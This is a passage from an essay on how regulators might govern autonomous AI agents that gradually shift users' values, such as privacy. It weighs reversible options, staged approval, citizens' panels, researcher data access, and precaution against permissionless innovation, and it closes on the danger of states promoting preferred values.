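Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve his dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology*, he advised decision-makers to assume they might be wrong and to prefer decisions whose errors they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He also advised them to keep other options open and to favour systems that would work tolerably well even if events did not go as expected.

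Keeping options open usually costs money. Suppose a tax office that accepts returns from agents is deciding whether to keep its counters open for people who don't want to give an agent their bank records. The counters cost €2 million a year. If the office closes them and the public wants them back after ten years, reopening them will cost €100 million. Keeping them open for those ten years costs €20 million, which is worthwhile if the chance that the public will want them back is more than one in five.

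A regulator could require the permissions Elena gives her agent to lapse every six months unless she renews them. It could also require the maker to let her take her data to a rival, and bar public services from turning away people without agents. These rules would work even if nobody had predicted which value would change. They wouldn't restore Elena's old view of privacy, since she might renew every permission without reading it, but they would make it easier for a newcomer who still cared about privacy to act on that value.

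Collingridge's advice to favor reversible options has a drawback. Railways and power grids required large commitments that were hard to undo, and a society that always followed this advice might never have built them. The advice suits agents better, since software is easier to change than a railway. Regulators should try hardest to preserve alternatives where institutions are coming to depend on agents.

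### Approval in stages

Drug regulators require small trials before large ones and keep watching for side effects after approval. A regulator could similarly allow an agent 10,000 users, then 100,000, then a million, with a review before each increase. If each stage had to last two years to reveal a shift like Elena's, the agent would reach the general public after six years. A firm that released a new version every three months would have replaced it 24 times by then.

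The regulator could overlap the stages, letting the second group start after six months and the general public after a year, while researchers kept following the first 10,000 users. An effect that takes two years to develop would then appear in the first group a year before it appeared in the public. This is a modest advantage, because by then millions of people would already have been using the agent for a year. The regulator would also have to license a series of versions instead of a single product, and decide which updates were large enough to restart the stages.

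Small firms may be unable to afford the wait. If only the largest makers could, more people would use the same agent and be affected by any slant it had.

### Public technology assessment

The United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the consequences of new technology. The office produced about 750 studies. In 1985 it reported that surveillance law had fallen behind technology such as email, and Congress drew on its work the following year when it extended wiretapping law to electronic communications. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended the office's funding, and some members complained that its reports took too long to be useful.

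The Danish Board of Technology, founded in the 1980s, has held consensus conferences in which about 15 citizens without special knowledge question experts for several days and write a report for parliament and the public. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, parliament excluded work on animals from a research programme. The board lost its public funding in the early 2010s and continued as a private foundation.

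These bodies clearly influenced legislation, but this is weak evidence that they could foresee a change in values. Critics say that assessments tend to reflect the interests of those who promote a technology, often firms and governments. Studying slow changes also requires an institution with secure funding for decades, and both bodies eventually lost their funding.

Citizens' panels could still help regulators notice such changes. Every five years, a new panel could consider the same case, such as whether an agent may read a friend's messages without asking the friend, and report its reasons as well as its verdict. A later panel might give a reason that nobody had thought of before, or forget one that had once seemed decisive.

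### Independent access to data

The maker of Elena's agent already has the most useful early evidence, since its records show refusals falling from 40% to 5%. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. An agent that runs errands might not count as either, so a regulator could extend this access to data from agents with millions of users.

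Researchers who study a loss of privacy shouldn't need to read anyone's messages. Monthly counts of refused permission requests, grouped by how long people have used the agent, would show whether long-standing users refuse less often than newcomers. Researchers would still have to survey people to find out whether their values had changed or they had only got used to clicking to approve.

Users could also donate their records, since the Chinese rules and European data protection law both give people ways to obtain copies. But people willing to share two years of conversations probably cared less about privacy to begin with, so a study of donated records could miss those whose values had changed the most.

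### Precaution or permission

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a version of the precautionary principle, agreeing that scientific uncertainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions require the promoter of a technology to prove that it is safe. The argument for applying the principle to autonomous agents is that a change in people's values may be hard to reverse, that the people affected may not ask anyone to reverse it, and that an agent's maker is better placed than the public to study such changes.

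Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks that people should generally be free to try new technologies, and that society should deal with problems as they arise. He points out that portable cameras caused alarm about privacy in the late nineteenth century, but people then adapted to them. This is a good argument against panic, but it doesn't show whether people lost anything by adapting. Adapting may partly mean coming to value privacy less, which is the change that defenders of precaution worry about.

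The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict precaution rules out every option, because regulating and waiting carry risks too. Delaying Elena's agent might mean a blind man still has to ask his daughter to read him his bank statements, when the agent could give him more privacy.

How long regulators should wait before allowing general use of an agent depends heavily on whether the harm would last. Suppose that general use is worth 1 unit a year to the public, so a two-year trial would forgo 2 units of benefit. The agent has a probability *p* of causing a shift in people's values that does *L* units of harm. If the trial would reveal any such shift in time, waiting prevents *pL* units of harm on average. If the shift would outlast the agent and *L* is 15, waiting is worthwhile when *p* is above 13%. If people would soon recover and *L* is 3, *p* must be above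 67%. If the trial detected only half of such shifts, the first threshold would rise to 27%, and waiting would never be worthwhile in the second case.

This supports different defaults for different uses. Precaution makes the most sense for agents that raise children or that people must use to deal with the state, because the effects may last and people can't easily refuse. It matters less for an adult who can switch products next month. But the calculation also requires somebody to decide whether caring less about privacy is a loss, and how large.

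### A state that watches values

A government that regulates how agents affect people's values may start to promote the values it prefers. The Cyberspace Administration of China already requires AI training data and output to be consistent with "core socialist values". The same rules that would protect a user's friendships also forbid companion bots to incite anyone to overthrow the socialist system.

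Democratic governments face a milder form of the temptation. The European Commission has run Eurobarometer, a regular survey of public opinion, since the 1970s. In *How the Eurobarometer Blurs the Line between Research and Propaganda* (2015), the political scientists Martin Höpner and Bojan Jurczyk argued that some of its questions were worded to produce answers favourable to European integration. Governments may also have an interest in leaving a shift in values alone, as when a government wants to read its citizens' messages and they stop minding surveillance.

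Yet a state can't avoid influencing values. It runs schools, and when it bans the collection of unnecessary data, it takes a position on privacy. If it doesn't measure value shifts, firms will still cause them and will know more about them than anyone else. As a reasonable compromise, an independent statistical office could measure values and publish the results, without a target for what people ought to think, while regulators make rules about how agents may influence people.

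A regulator that learned about Elena and the agent's other users could require the agent to ask again for each permission and to get her friends' consent before reading their messages. It shouldn't order the agent to persuade her that privacy matters. Hearing the argument might do her good, but she should be able to hear it from someone who is free to disagree with the government.
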